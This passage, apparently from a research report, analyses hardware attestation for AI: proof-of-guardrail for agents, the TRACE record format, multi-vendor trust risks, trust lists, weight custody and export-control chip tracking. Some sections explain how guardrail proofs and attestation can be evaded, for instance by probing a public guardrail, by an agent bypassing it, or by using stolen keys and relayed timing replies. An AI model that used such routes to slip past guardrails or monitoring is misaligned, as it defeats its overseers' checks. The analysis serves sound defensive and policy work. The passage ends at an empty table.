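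Everyone also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. This makes the score more credible but the weights and questions less safe, since one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

### Attesting a safeguard

Someone who uses another company's agent normally has to take that company's word that it has a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, answers or actions and can block them. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a guardrail ran when an agent wrote a particular answer. This differs from an evaluator's score, which describes a model before people use it.

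In one system, the agent's developer puts an open-source guardrail in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and then loads the agent, which can stay secret. Each proof contains a hash of the guardrail's code and a hash of the user's message and the answer. Researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail, altering the proof, or altering the answer. The check caught all 210 attempts.

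Running in the TEE made answers and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and producing a proof added about a tenth of a second. Because the enclave has to hold its whole operating system in memory, it cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server, but still only 19 cents.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety. One guardrail they tested, Meta's Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and an unsafe answer that got past it would still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also try different wordings against it until one gets through. A flaw in the program around the guardrail might also let the undisclosed agent bypass the guardrail.

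The prototype also proves less than its name suggests. The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran outside the TEE and responded through an API. The proof shows that the approved program sent the text to a stated service for checking, but not which model that service used. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services, but a user who wants proof that Llama Guard did the checking would need its host to offer attestation too.

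### What is available in December 2026

Two 2026 surveys by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester differ on how ready the technology is. In April, Ansari (2026) judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that using TEEs to prove to a regulator what an AI chip is doing still required research and development. One reason was that protected computing didn't yet work across several GPUs. The documents from Intel and NVIDIA show that it now works across eight, though a frontier training run uses many thousands. The other reason, which still applies, was that attackers can sometimes infer a TEE's secrets from its power use or timing. A government checking a rival state's chips has to assume that the rival will try this.

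*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated attested inference (proving what produced a model's answers) as "near-term", or about two to three years away. The two ratings are compatible because a hospital checking a cloud company faces a much weaker opponent than a government checking another state.

The September survey found that Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but didn't offer attested answers through their model APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such product. Ansari concluded that product decisions were the main obstacle to attested inference, since the technology already existed.

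This is mostly right, but the survey left out Microsoft's Azure. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a TEE under a policy that outsiders can check. Developers also have a practical reason for caution, because they look for misuse by examining what customers send and need another method if they can't read the prompts. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed one called Private Safety Processing, which looks for risks across several interactions without giving staff access to the content.

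The survey relied on vendors' documents from May, and the market has changed since. In September the Canadian developer Cohere began offering inference in TEEs and said it would publish the code that serves its models, so that independent auditors could confirm that the code doesn't log or leak data. On 25 November OpenAI announced a trial of Private Inference. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, the service uses protected hardware and is open to a small group of companies, with no date for a wider launch. OpenAI is still acquiring suitable computing capacity, so limited capacity, as well as product decisions, may be delaying that launch.

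OpenAI also has a legal motive to make users' chats unreadable to itself, because it couldn't then hand over their text in a lawsuit. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts that OpenAI had to produce 20 million users' chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times.

IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works, so it isn't clear what customers will be able to verify. With an open-weight model, the hospital can hash the weights itself and compare the result with the attested hash. With a closed model, it would see only a hash that the developer supplied. It could still tell whether the developer had swapped the model since yesterday, but it could learn about the model itself only from an evaluator who had tested that version.

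## Design problems when several vendors attest

If the hospital in the last example also rents machines from a second cloud company, the new evidence may come from AMD's processors instead of Intel's, with different contents and certificates. A common format would save the hospital from writing new software for every supplier, but agreeing on a format is the easier part of the problem.

### TRACE and the companies behind it

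TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records of what an AI agent ran on, which rules applied to it and which tools it used. OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI in trusted execution environments (TEEs), introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the specification, which it said OPAQUE had developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

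NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, isn't on that list, and neither are Google and Amazon, which design their own. The first version of TRACE accepts evidence from NVIDIA's H100, but a format is harder to keep current if the chip's maker has no part in it.

TRACE mostly combines existing standards. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own description, gives an example record for an agent that processes payments.

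| Part of the record | In the example | Standard used |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A single signed token | EAT, a message format for the attestation roles in RATS |
| Agent's identity | "payments-processor" | SPIFFE |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Two formats for listing a model's components |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP, with its measurement | EAT |
| Rules | Hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it | None |
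| Activity | Three tool calls, on confidential data | MCP and A2A |
| Build | Which tool built the software | SLSA |
| Verdict | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR |
| Public log | Link to an entry that nobody can quietly change | SCITT |

The chip attests the hardware measurement, but the hash of a hosted model's weights is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. According to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a record from OPAQUE's open-source gateway currently covers the tools the agent called, the decision on each call and the policy in force. The gateway doesn't yet attest the tool's side of the exchange.

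TRACE is still a draft, and there is little evidence of serious use. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this figure, like MCP's, probably overstates the number of users. The gateway's page, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), names no organisation that uses it in production, although it has a list that such organisations can join. The gateway now labels its records as version 0.2, with a different identifier from the one in the June specification. A verifier that accepts only the June identifier would reject them. AgenTrust warns that more such changes may come before version 1.0.

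TRACE's governance has also changed. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* reproduces an early announcement that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the group from their statements.

OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the result. Its slides show that its paid platform includes its own verifier, which relies on certificates and services from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that in this model producing the evidence is free and the business is vouching for it at scale. He also concedes that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

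### The same verdict from different evidence

Suppose the hospital accepts any record whose verdict is "affirming". The verdict could rest on quite different facts, depending on who signed the evidence.

| Signer | What the evidence covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor (TDX) | The virtual machine at launch, and later software that the machine adds to extra registers | The GPU |
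| AMD processor (SEV-SNP) | The virtual machine at launch | The GPU, and later software unless something else records it |
| NVIDIA GPU | The GPU's firmware, driver and protected mode | The model, and everything on the processor |
| Google's virtual security chip | The boot process and the core of the operating system | Whether Google's own software is honest |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, which explains that Google manages this virtual chip in software. A signature from the cloud company's software gives the hospital little protection from that company.

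A poorly chosen default can make this worse. OPAQUE's gateway rates evidence from a security chip of this type as "medium" and evidence from Intel's and AMD's TEEs as "high". But when it chooses automatically, it checks for a security chip before either TEE (except on Microsoft's protected machines) and uses the first one it finds. A machine with both would probably produce the weaker evidence, and the record would still be valid.

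MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, treats this as a general problem in its *CRAF Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), which notes that the same signed statement can mean different things depending on how far the customer trusts the provider. The companion document, *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the running program. A record that stated which of these it covered would be much harder to misread.

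The hospital can also ignore the verdict and write its own rules for each platform, since a TRACE record names the platform and gives the measurement. That is safer, but it brings back much of the work the common format was meant to save. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft for a competing type of receipt, leaves out the verdict and treats the receipt as evidence that somebody still has to appraise.

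Linux has had a common way for programs to request attestation reports since version 6.7, but the reports themselves still differ. Dan Williams, the Intel engineer who submitted the change, explained in Phoronix's *Linux 6.7 Adds A Cross-Vendor Solution For Confidential Computing Attestation Reports* that there would ideally have been one report format, but each manufacturer had invented its own.

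### Tying the GPU to the processor

A verifier checking a machine that runs a large model needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and the two pieces of evidence must describe the same run. Otherwise a dishonest operator could run the model on an unprotected GPU and still present two valid signatures, one from a protected CPU and one from a protected GPU in another building.

Sending both chips the same random number proves that both reports are fresh, but not that the chips are connected, because the operator can forward the number to the other building. The approved software on the processor therefore has to open an encrypted connection to the GPU, check that the GPU's report comes from the other end of that connection, and refuse to send data anywhere else. The hospital can rely on this only because the processor's evidence shows which software is doing the checking. *C8s* (2026),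 a design for running protected workloads across many machines, combines the GPU's evidence with the processor's in one report and makes the processor the anchor for both.

OPAQUE's other standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, applies the same idea to model weights on a customer's machine. The machine gets the decryption key only if the evidence from its processor and, where required, its GPU belongs to the same launch, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

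OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is a much weaker check because its 91 tests use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's signatures. A product can pass all of them without ever verifying a real GPU.

TRACE doesn't fully solve the binding problem yet. The hardware part of its example record has room for one platform and one measurement, but an AI server has at least two kinds of chip that matter. The gateway's support for NVIDIA GPUs is still planned, and the AIR draft also leaves GPU evidence for later. Both formats currently work best for programs that run on the CPU alone, which excludes most large models.

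### When the expected values change

A harmless update fails the verifier's comparison just as an attack would. If the cloud company installs a firmware fix overnight, the hospital must either withhold its key the next morning and lose the service, or release the key and risk that the change was an attack.

Using more vendors means updating more expected values. Suppose a hospital updates its own software every two weeks and runs it on five vendors' platforms. The platforms calculate their measurements differently, so each release needs five expected values, or 130 a year. If each platform's firmware also changes six times a year, the total is 160, compared with 32 for a single platform.

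The hospital can calculate the values for software it built, but for some of the firmware it has to trust the manufacturer's list. CENSUS, a security company that tested Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together on Google's cloud, reports in *challenging the boundaries of cc* that outsiders can't independently verify parts of the firmware at the base of the chain.

Vendors can reduce the disruption by publishing signed values before they install an update, so that customers accept both the old and new versions for a week or two. However, the flawed version also stays acceptable for that long. A customer could instead accept any version that a given builder has signed, above a minimum version number. This nearly eliminates the list, but a builder could then sign a malicious version for a single victim. Publishing every signed version in a public log, as TRACE's use of SCITT allows, makes such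 an attack much easier to notice.

Some operators will loosen the check. OPAQUE's gateway lets operators leave the expected measurement unset. Evidence stays valid for 24 hours by default, and the operator decides whether expired evidence stops the gateway or only triggers a warning. An outsider who receives a record should ask about these settings, because a valid signature shows very little if nobody compared the signed measurement with an expected value.

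### Revoked chips and honest owners

Revoking the certificate of a stolen signing key works well when the manufacturer knows which chip is affected. If it knows only that one key has leaked from a batch of 10,000 chips, it can either revoke the whole batch, which stops the thief but also cuts off 9,999 uncompromised machines, or revoke nothing and leave the thief with a key that verifiers still accept.

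Some owners can recover with a firmware update. AMD's SEV-SNP processors derive a signing key partly from the firmware version, so a patched chip gets a new key and verifiers can refuse the old one. NVIDIA says its GPUs' private keys are fused in at manufacture, and software can't replace a fused key. A hospital with a revoked GPU might be able to use it only for work that doesn't need attestation.

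The harm depends a good deal on how abruptly the verifier acts. It could immediately stop releasing new keys to the affected machines but let a hospital finish work in progress, provided the hospital's data isn't worth much to the suspected attacker. A grace period would be a mistake for frontier model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. The hospital can also protect itself by keeping an approved machine from a second manufacturer, which is one of the better reasons to accept more than one manufacturer.

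### What the evidence gives away

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that each device has its own key. The attestation evidence therefore also identifies the machine, and two customers who compare certificates can find out that they share a server, even if the cloud company never told them.

The same keys can reveal a developer's capacity. Suppose a developer attaches evidence from the machine to every answer. A competitor sends 100 requests and finds that five of the 4,950 possible pairs of answers came from the same machine. If requests go to machines at random, the chance that two answers share a machine is 1/N, where N is the number of machines, so the developer has roughly 1,000 machines. A few thousand requests would give a fairly precise count, which companies usually keep secret.

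Software hashes leak information too. Anyone can build the public versions of an open-source program and compare the hashes to learn which version a hospital runs, and therefore which known flaws it has. The gateway's records list the name of each tool, the class of data and the decision. Even without any patient's details, they can show that the hospital sends confidential data to a particular supplier.

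A verifier can examine the full evidence and give the customer only a short result. This hides the details from everyone else, but the verifier learns a lot about everybody. Alternatively, a chip can use cryptography to prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without showing which one it is. Intel used such a scheme in earlier chips. This approach makes revocation harder, because the manufacturer has to exclude a stolen key that it cannot recognise in the usual way.

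### Small and open hardware makers

To take part, a chip maker needs a factory process that gives each chip a secret key, a certificate service that stays online for years, published firmware values and a team to handle flaws. The cost of all this hardly depends on how many chips the company sells. If it comes to $5 million a year, a company that sells a million chips a year pays $5 per chip, and one that sells 10,000 pays $500.

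Customers still have to trust the chip manufacturer when the processor design is open. RISC-V is a processor design standard that anyone may use without a licence fee. *CoVE* (2023) proposes how to build protected virtual machines on RISC-V, and says that the silicon manufacturer should certify the component that holds the keys. Anyone can check a published design for flaws, but a customer also has to know that the chip in the server follows the design and that the factory didn't keep a copy of the key.

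Closed designs are harder for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, reports that the lack of public detail makes it difficult to judge whether the protection would withstand attacks. A large maker can get its evidence accepted even if outsiders can't properly inspect its design, while a small maker with a fully public design may be unable to afford the certificates.

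The format can keep newcomers out. TRACE's first version lists four supported platforms: Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, the NVIDIA H100 and OPAQUE's own. A general entry for protected GPUs is planned, but Arm, RISC-V and Google's TPUs are missing. Support for OPAQUE's platform requires contacting the maintainers.

Someone also has to write verification code for each new platform. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes sending that code along with the evidence and running it in a sandbox, where it can't affect the rest of the verifier. The customer can then keep the same verifier and add a rule for which code and results to accept. In tests, this took about as long as ordinary verification. It would help a small maker with the engineering, but the maker would still have to persuade customers to write the rule.

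Another option is to separate the root of trust from the processor. CNCF (2025), the Linux Foundation's cloud software group, asks how companies could use Intel's or AMD's memory encryption without depending entirely on keys those vendors control. A separate security chip from another company could sign part of the evidence. This only partly reduces dependence on the processor maker, since a processor with a backdoor could still leak the contents of memory whatever the other chip signs.

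### One weak vendor out of five

Suppose a developer releases its model weights to any machine with valid evidence from any of five vendors. Each vendor has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that lets somebody forge its evidence. If compromises are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.

| Vendors accepted | At least one compromised within a year | Within five years |
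|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

A forger needs only one compromised vendor because the forger chooses which vendor's evidence to send. Someone with a stolen AMD key can claim to be running the approved software on an AMD machine, whatever the real hardware is. Strong security at the other four vendors does not prevent this.

The 2% figure is an assumption, and some compromises are more serious than others. Someone who steals one chip's key can imitate one machine until the manufacturer revokes the key, but stealing the manufacturer's root key would let them create fake credentials for any number of nonexistent machines. Shared components would also make vendors fail together more often than these figures suggest, because the figures assume that failures are independent.

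Even a single server can depend on two vendors. If it has an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the weights pass through both, and a forged report from either could expose them. The verifier still needs evidence from both chips, but if each vendor has the same 2% chance of failure, the risk is the roughly 4% chance that at least one fails, rather than the tiny chance that both do.

Requiring two vendors to agree does help establish whether a result is true. If an evaluator repeats a test on machines from two vendors, a forger has to compromise both. The chance that at least two of the five vendors fail in the same year is about 0.4%. As with attested safety tests, though, this protects only the result, and it makes the weights easier to steal.

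The obvious remedy is to accept fewer vendors, but higher prices could cancel the benefit. Going from five vendors to two lowers the yearly risk of a leak by 5.6 percentage points, which is worth about $2.8 million a year if a leak would cost the developer $50 million. A developer that spends $100 million a year on compute would lose that entire benefit if the two remaining vendors raised their prices by 3%. The three excluded vendors would also sell fewer chips, so they would have less money to spend on the security that might get them accepted again.

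The same calculation gives the opposite result for the weights of a frontier model, because a leak could cost billions and can't be undone. A developer can accept fewer vendors when more is at stake, such as two for its best model and five for a model whose weights will be public in a few months. Relying on a single vendor is risky in a different way, because if that vendor is compromised, every customer must either shut down or carry on with evidence that nobody can trust.

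### Machines in a hostile owner's hands

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can extract attestation keys from some current chips. Manufacturers generally don't promise to prevent this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that manufacturers design TEEs on the assumption that the data centre operator won't physically attack the hardware, yet ordinary attestation can't show where a machine is or who can touch it.

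This matters most for sending valuable weights to a customer's own premises, which is the use developers and governments find most attractive. OPAQUE's Siddique says that the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer", but that customer has physical access to the machine. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or stolen, and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this.

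A government should therefore not allow the export of frontier weights based on attestation alone, and a treaty limiting training runs couldn't rely on it alone either. Both would also need some control over the site where the chips run, such as inspections, cameras, or a data-centre operator that both sides trust. Attestation is still useful against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who can't get to the hardware, which covers most of the hospital's concerns.

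*Proof of Cloud* proposes tying a protected machine to a known data centre, so that a customer can reject one located elsewhere. This protects against a thief who takes a server home, but not against a data-centre operator who attacks its own machines. It also requires machines to be identifiable, which conflicts with the privacy measures above. Another approach is to limit the damage a forged attestation can do. *Crossroads* (2026), a system for handling assets across several blockchains, uses TEEs only as an optional extra layer, and its main guarantees hold without them. A developer can't do quite the same with weights, since the machine has to decrypt them to run the model.

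### One verifier, several verifiers or none in the middle

A customer with machines from several vendors can have the evidence checked in three ways.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared verifier for all vendors | One result and one set of rules | A fault or a lenient rule affects everyone |
| A separate verifier for each vendor | Each maker knows its own evidence best | The customer combines the results, and each maker judges its own chips |
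| A cross-vendor protocol | Machines check each other directly | Each machine still has to trust the other maker's root key |

The shared verifier is the most convenient option, but it adds another point of failure. If it has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, the overall yearly risk rises from 9.6% with the five vendors alone to 11.4%. Its code grows with every platform it supports, and *TrustMee* warns that this code is complex and prone to flaws. In an ordinary verifier, a bug in the code for a rarely used chip could let an attacker corrupt the results for all the others, which is the reason for the sandbox.

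Separate verifiers avoid this concentration but leave the customer with the binding problem. One vendor's service may approve the processor and another's may approve the GPU without either confirming that the two chips are in the same machine. A large cloud customer can write software to check that, but a hospital would probably rather pay someone else to do it.

Cross-vendor protocols suit a different case, in which two protected programs need to check each other. For example, the hospital's agent, running on AMD hardware, might need to send a claim to an insurer's agent on Intel hardware. Without a common protocol, each platform has to include verification software for every other platform, so five platforms need 20 pieces in total. The Hema protocol, described in *Know Thy Neighbor*, is designed to avoid this duplication. An earlier design, in *Towards Heterogeneous Remote Attestation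 Protocols*, connects Intel's older SGX enclaves with machines that use separate security chips.

A protocol like this removes an intermediary but doesn't change the weakest-link figures. The insurer's agent still accepts anything signed with a valid AMD key, including a stolen one.

The hospital's best choice is probably a small open-source verifier that it runs itself or hires an independent firm to run, using expected values from the chip makers and its software suppliers. Siddique says OPAQUE's free verifier can check records offline and that the project has validated it on genuine AMD and Intel evidence, but not yet on evidence from separate security chips. If enough customers can check records this way, paying for a commercial verifier remains an optional convenience.

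## Who decides which attestations count

A hospital that runs its own verifier still has to decide whose signatures to trust. A trust list contains the roots, certifiers or devices whose attestations a system accepts. Even when the attestation format is open, whoever maintains the list decides what goes on it. A developer could refuse to send model weights to a new manufacturer's chips even if the chips produced valid attestations in a format that everyone supports.

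The keeper of a trust list can:

- admit a newcomer or refuse it
- suspend a maker it has already admitted, which may cut off that maker's customers the same day
- charge for admission, or demand audits that cost a small applicant about as much as a large one
- change the criteria, so that a device that passed in April fails in May.

These powers are sometimes weak. The hospital can add a chip maker to its list in a few minutes without asking anyone, and a chip maker it rejects can sell to other hospitals. The keeper of a list becomes a gatekeeper mainly when most people copy that list, as they do with web browsers and Android phones, or when the keeper also holds something scarce, such as the weights of the best model.

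### Web certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which an issuer states that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Anyone can write a certificate in the standard format, but the browser accepts it only if the signatures lead back to an issuer on the browser's trust list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists, and very few users change them.

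All four publish their requirements, which include regular independent audits, and Mozilla holds a public discussion before it admits an issuer. Admission can still take years. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, started in 2015 with an established issuer vouching for it. It was not on all the major lists in its own right until August 2018.

An issuer practically needs to be on all four lists, because a website has to work in every major browser and few owners would accept a certificate that fails for even 5% of their visitors. Each list's keeper therefore has something close to a veto. Attested machines differ, because a chip maker that one AI developer rejects may still be able to supply another.

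Every issuer on the list can vouch for any website, so a careless or hacked one can create a false certificate for a bank it has never dealt with. Public logs, known as Certificate Transparency, make such certificates easier to find:

1. The issuer sends each new certificate to public logs, usually at least two, and each log returns a signed promise to include it.
2. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without these promises.
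3. Each log publishes a hash calculated from all its entries. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect it.
4. The bank searches the logs for certificates that name its address but that it never ordered.

A thief can still use a false certificate until somebody notices it. The logs also need their own trust list, and browser makers decide which logs are on it.

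In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created it as a test. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more unauthorised Symantec certificates in the logs. Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong and that Google had singled it out. Both figures could be right, because the 30,000 were certificates issued under poor supervision, and nobody had shown that most of them were wrong.

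Symantec had issued roughly 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, so removing it overnight would have broken many websites. Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates between April and October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

No court or regulator took part, and Symantec had no independent body to appeal to. Google also had a conflict of interest, because it had announced its own certificate issuer two months before proposing the removal. But outsiders could check the evidence in the logs and dispute the proposal on public mailing lists, and Mozilla, which doesn't sell certificates, adopted a similar plan. It would be much harder to believe a keeper that removed a chip maker on secret evidence.

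### Google's check on Android phones

Play Integrity is a Google service that tells an app whether it is running on a phone that Google has certified. A banking app can request a verdict from Google when a customer logs in, for instance, and the bank decides what to do with it. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* explains that the verdict can cover whether the user got the app from Google Play, whether anyone has altered the app, and whether the phone is a genuine certified device. Apps can also check whether other software on the phone could capture the screen or control the device, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*.

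Many apps won't run after a bad verdict, which shuts out people who have replaced their phone's software with another version of Android. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's app stopped letting some owners control their cars from phones running GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security and privacy. Volkswagen's support staff wrote that the app relied on "certified Android standards". Users have made the same complaint about the EU's digital identity wallet. A person could therefore lose access to official digital documents on their phone because an American company has not certified the phone's operating system.

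Google can also change the criteria for every app at once. In May 2025 it automatically moved all apps to new verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later. Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* says the strongest verdict now requires a security update released within the past year, and that an app must have been installed or updated by Google Play. A bank that required the strongest verdict would have started rejecting some older phones without changing its own policy.

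Requiring recent updates clearly improves security, and checking the phone also makes it harder for criminals to use altered apps or run thousands of fake phones on a server. A Google manager quoted by Android Authority said that apps using the service had over 80% less unauthorised use than other apps. But companies that adopt the check probably invest more in other defences too, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

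GrapheneOS's developers object that certification measures Google's approval more than security. In Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, they call their system "far more secure than anything" Google permits. They have an interest in saying so, but their objection is reasonable. Under the criteria, a certified phone last updated eleven months ago can get the strongest verdict, while a phone running GrapheneOS with this month's update can't.

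App makers don't have to use Google's list. Android also has a standard hardware attestation system, and GrapheneOS points out that an app can use it to accept other operating systems by listing the fingerprints of their keys. A bank could accept GrapheneOS this way without Google's approval. The system also supports roots of trust other than Google's.

Most banks have little reason to keep a separate list of approved systems. If a bank has two million customers and one in a thousand uses an alternative system, the list would serve 2,000 people. At €100,000 a year, it would cost €50 for each of them, and the bank would get the blame if it admitted an insecure system. Google's power over these phones comes mostly from being the convenient default, and opening the format further would not change that.

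The law has not dealt with this yet. Clubic's *Android : l'Europe s'attaque au système secret de Google qui contrôle vos applications* notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't directly target Play Integrity. *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls* (Lasota, Palepu and Presutti, 2026) argues that Google's control over Android is moving from contracts to decisions about what counts as trusted. It cites the 1968 US Carterfone decision, which let people attach other companies' devices to the telephone network if they did no harm. A similar rule for phones would require apps to accept any system that meets published security requirements, whoever made it.

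### A European alternative and its critics

Four European companies, Volla, Murena, Iodé and Apostrophy, are developing a replacement called Unified Attestation. heise online's *Paying without Google* describes its three parts. A service in the operating system lets an app check whether the system meets security requirements, a decentralised service validates the system's certificate, and an open test suite checks an operating system on a particular phone model. The members plan to certify one another's products and want to bring the project under the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software.

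GrapheneOS asked app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation. Its main argument, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026), is that companies that sell phones shouldn't decide which operating systems may run apps. GrapheneOS also says that the project's members have put a centralised list on top of Android's existing attestation to admit their own products and exclude others.

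The second accusation goes further than the published plan supports, since the plan is supposed to let other Google-free systems join. But four small competitors that certify one another do have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to be lenient with each other and strict with a fifth. The open test suite would help if passing it guaranteed admission, because an outsider could then prove that the members had excluded it unfairly. The test results are only advisory if the members can still vote against a system that passes.

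GrapheneOS wants the EU to ban attestation, according to Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*. Failing that, it wants governments and banks to set the standards, with free certification for even the smallest projects. Public standards would be a clear improvement on Google's certification. But if each bank kept its own list, a small operating system would have to persuade thousands of banks. A shared list run by people who don't sell phones would probably serve it better.

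When Galaxus described Unified Attestation, technical work on it had only just begun and there was no public timetable. Publishers of government apps in Scandinavia were considering using it. Their decision matters more than the quality of the code, because a trust list has no effect until apps rely on it.

### Weights that stay locked after delivery

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released in September 2026, the developer that owns the model weights also decides which attestations count. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and signs the conditions under which a machine may unlock them. Each time the model starts, a key broker service checks the machine's evidence and releases the key only if the evidence meets every condition. Help Net Security reports that the developer can also withdraw access later if those conditions change.

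This gives a customer something between an open-weight model and an API. The prompts and answers can stay on machines the customer controls, as many governments want from a "sovereign" cloud within their borders, but the customer can't start the model without a key. Suppose a French ministry installs an American developer's model in Paris, and the American government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, as it did with Fable 5 in June. The developer could tell the broker to refuse the next request for a key. A model already running might continue until it restarts, unless the conditions require the machine to renew its key.

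The ministry could negotiate for an independent company to run a broker in France, under conditions that the developer can't change alone. The specification is open, so the builder doesn't have to run the broker itself. A large government might get these terms for an older model, but a developer would probably refuse them for its best one, because control over the key is its main protection against theft.

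The public tests check the protocol's logic, not real chips. The public demonstration is similarly limited because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with a placeholder for the real key. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps show that nobody tampered with one of the builds, but both could still contain the same flaw.

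OPAQUE's own trials on real hardware are better evidence that the design is practical, though a builder would still need to test the machine it plans to use. Neither the tests nor the trials cover the disputes most likely to affect a customer, such as those that arise when a builder withdraws access unfairly or a broker goes out of business.

### Exported chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would use attestation to enforce American export controls. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

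The bill is close to becoming law. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final annual defence bill, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In November, the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

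According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Act accepts inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself as checks. Signals are reportedly the cheapest and the hardest to evade.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets the signed answer back in two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, because networks are often slow. A thief who had extracted the chip's signing key could also fake a fast answer by leaving a cheap computer in Singapore to reply for it.

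Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, relies on how long signals take to travel between customers' machines and Nvidia's own servers, according to TechRound. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small share of those in use.

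Chip makers had previously been much less willing. In March, the industry association that Nvidia belongs to called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. After the November announcement, it is hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible for recent chips, though older ones may be more difficult to track.

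Under this arrangement, the Commerce Department would decide which places and users are acceptable, and Nvidia would do much of the checking on its own customers. Nvidia knows its chips best, but it earns money from the companies it would have to report. The department could repeat a sample of the checks from its own servers, but it may struggle to do much more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the bureau that enforces export controls has very limited resources.

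Knowing where a chip is gives a government less power than being able to switch it off. *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act cannot be read to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside permitted areas. Foster plans to propose a much stronger measure next year, under which operators of advanced chips would need a licence and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Whoever kept the list of licences could then stop a data centre in another country without seizing any machines.

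### How the lists compare

| | Web certificates | Play Integrity | Weight Custody Manifest | Chip location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
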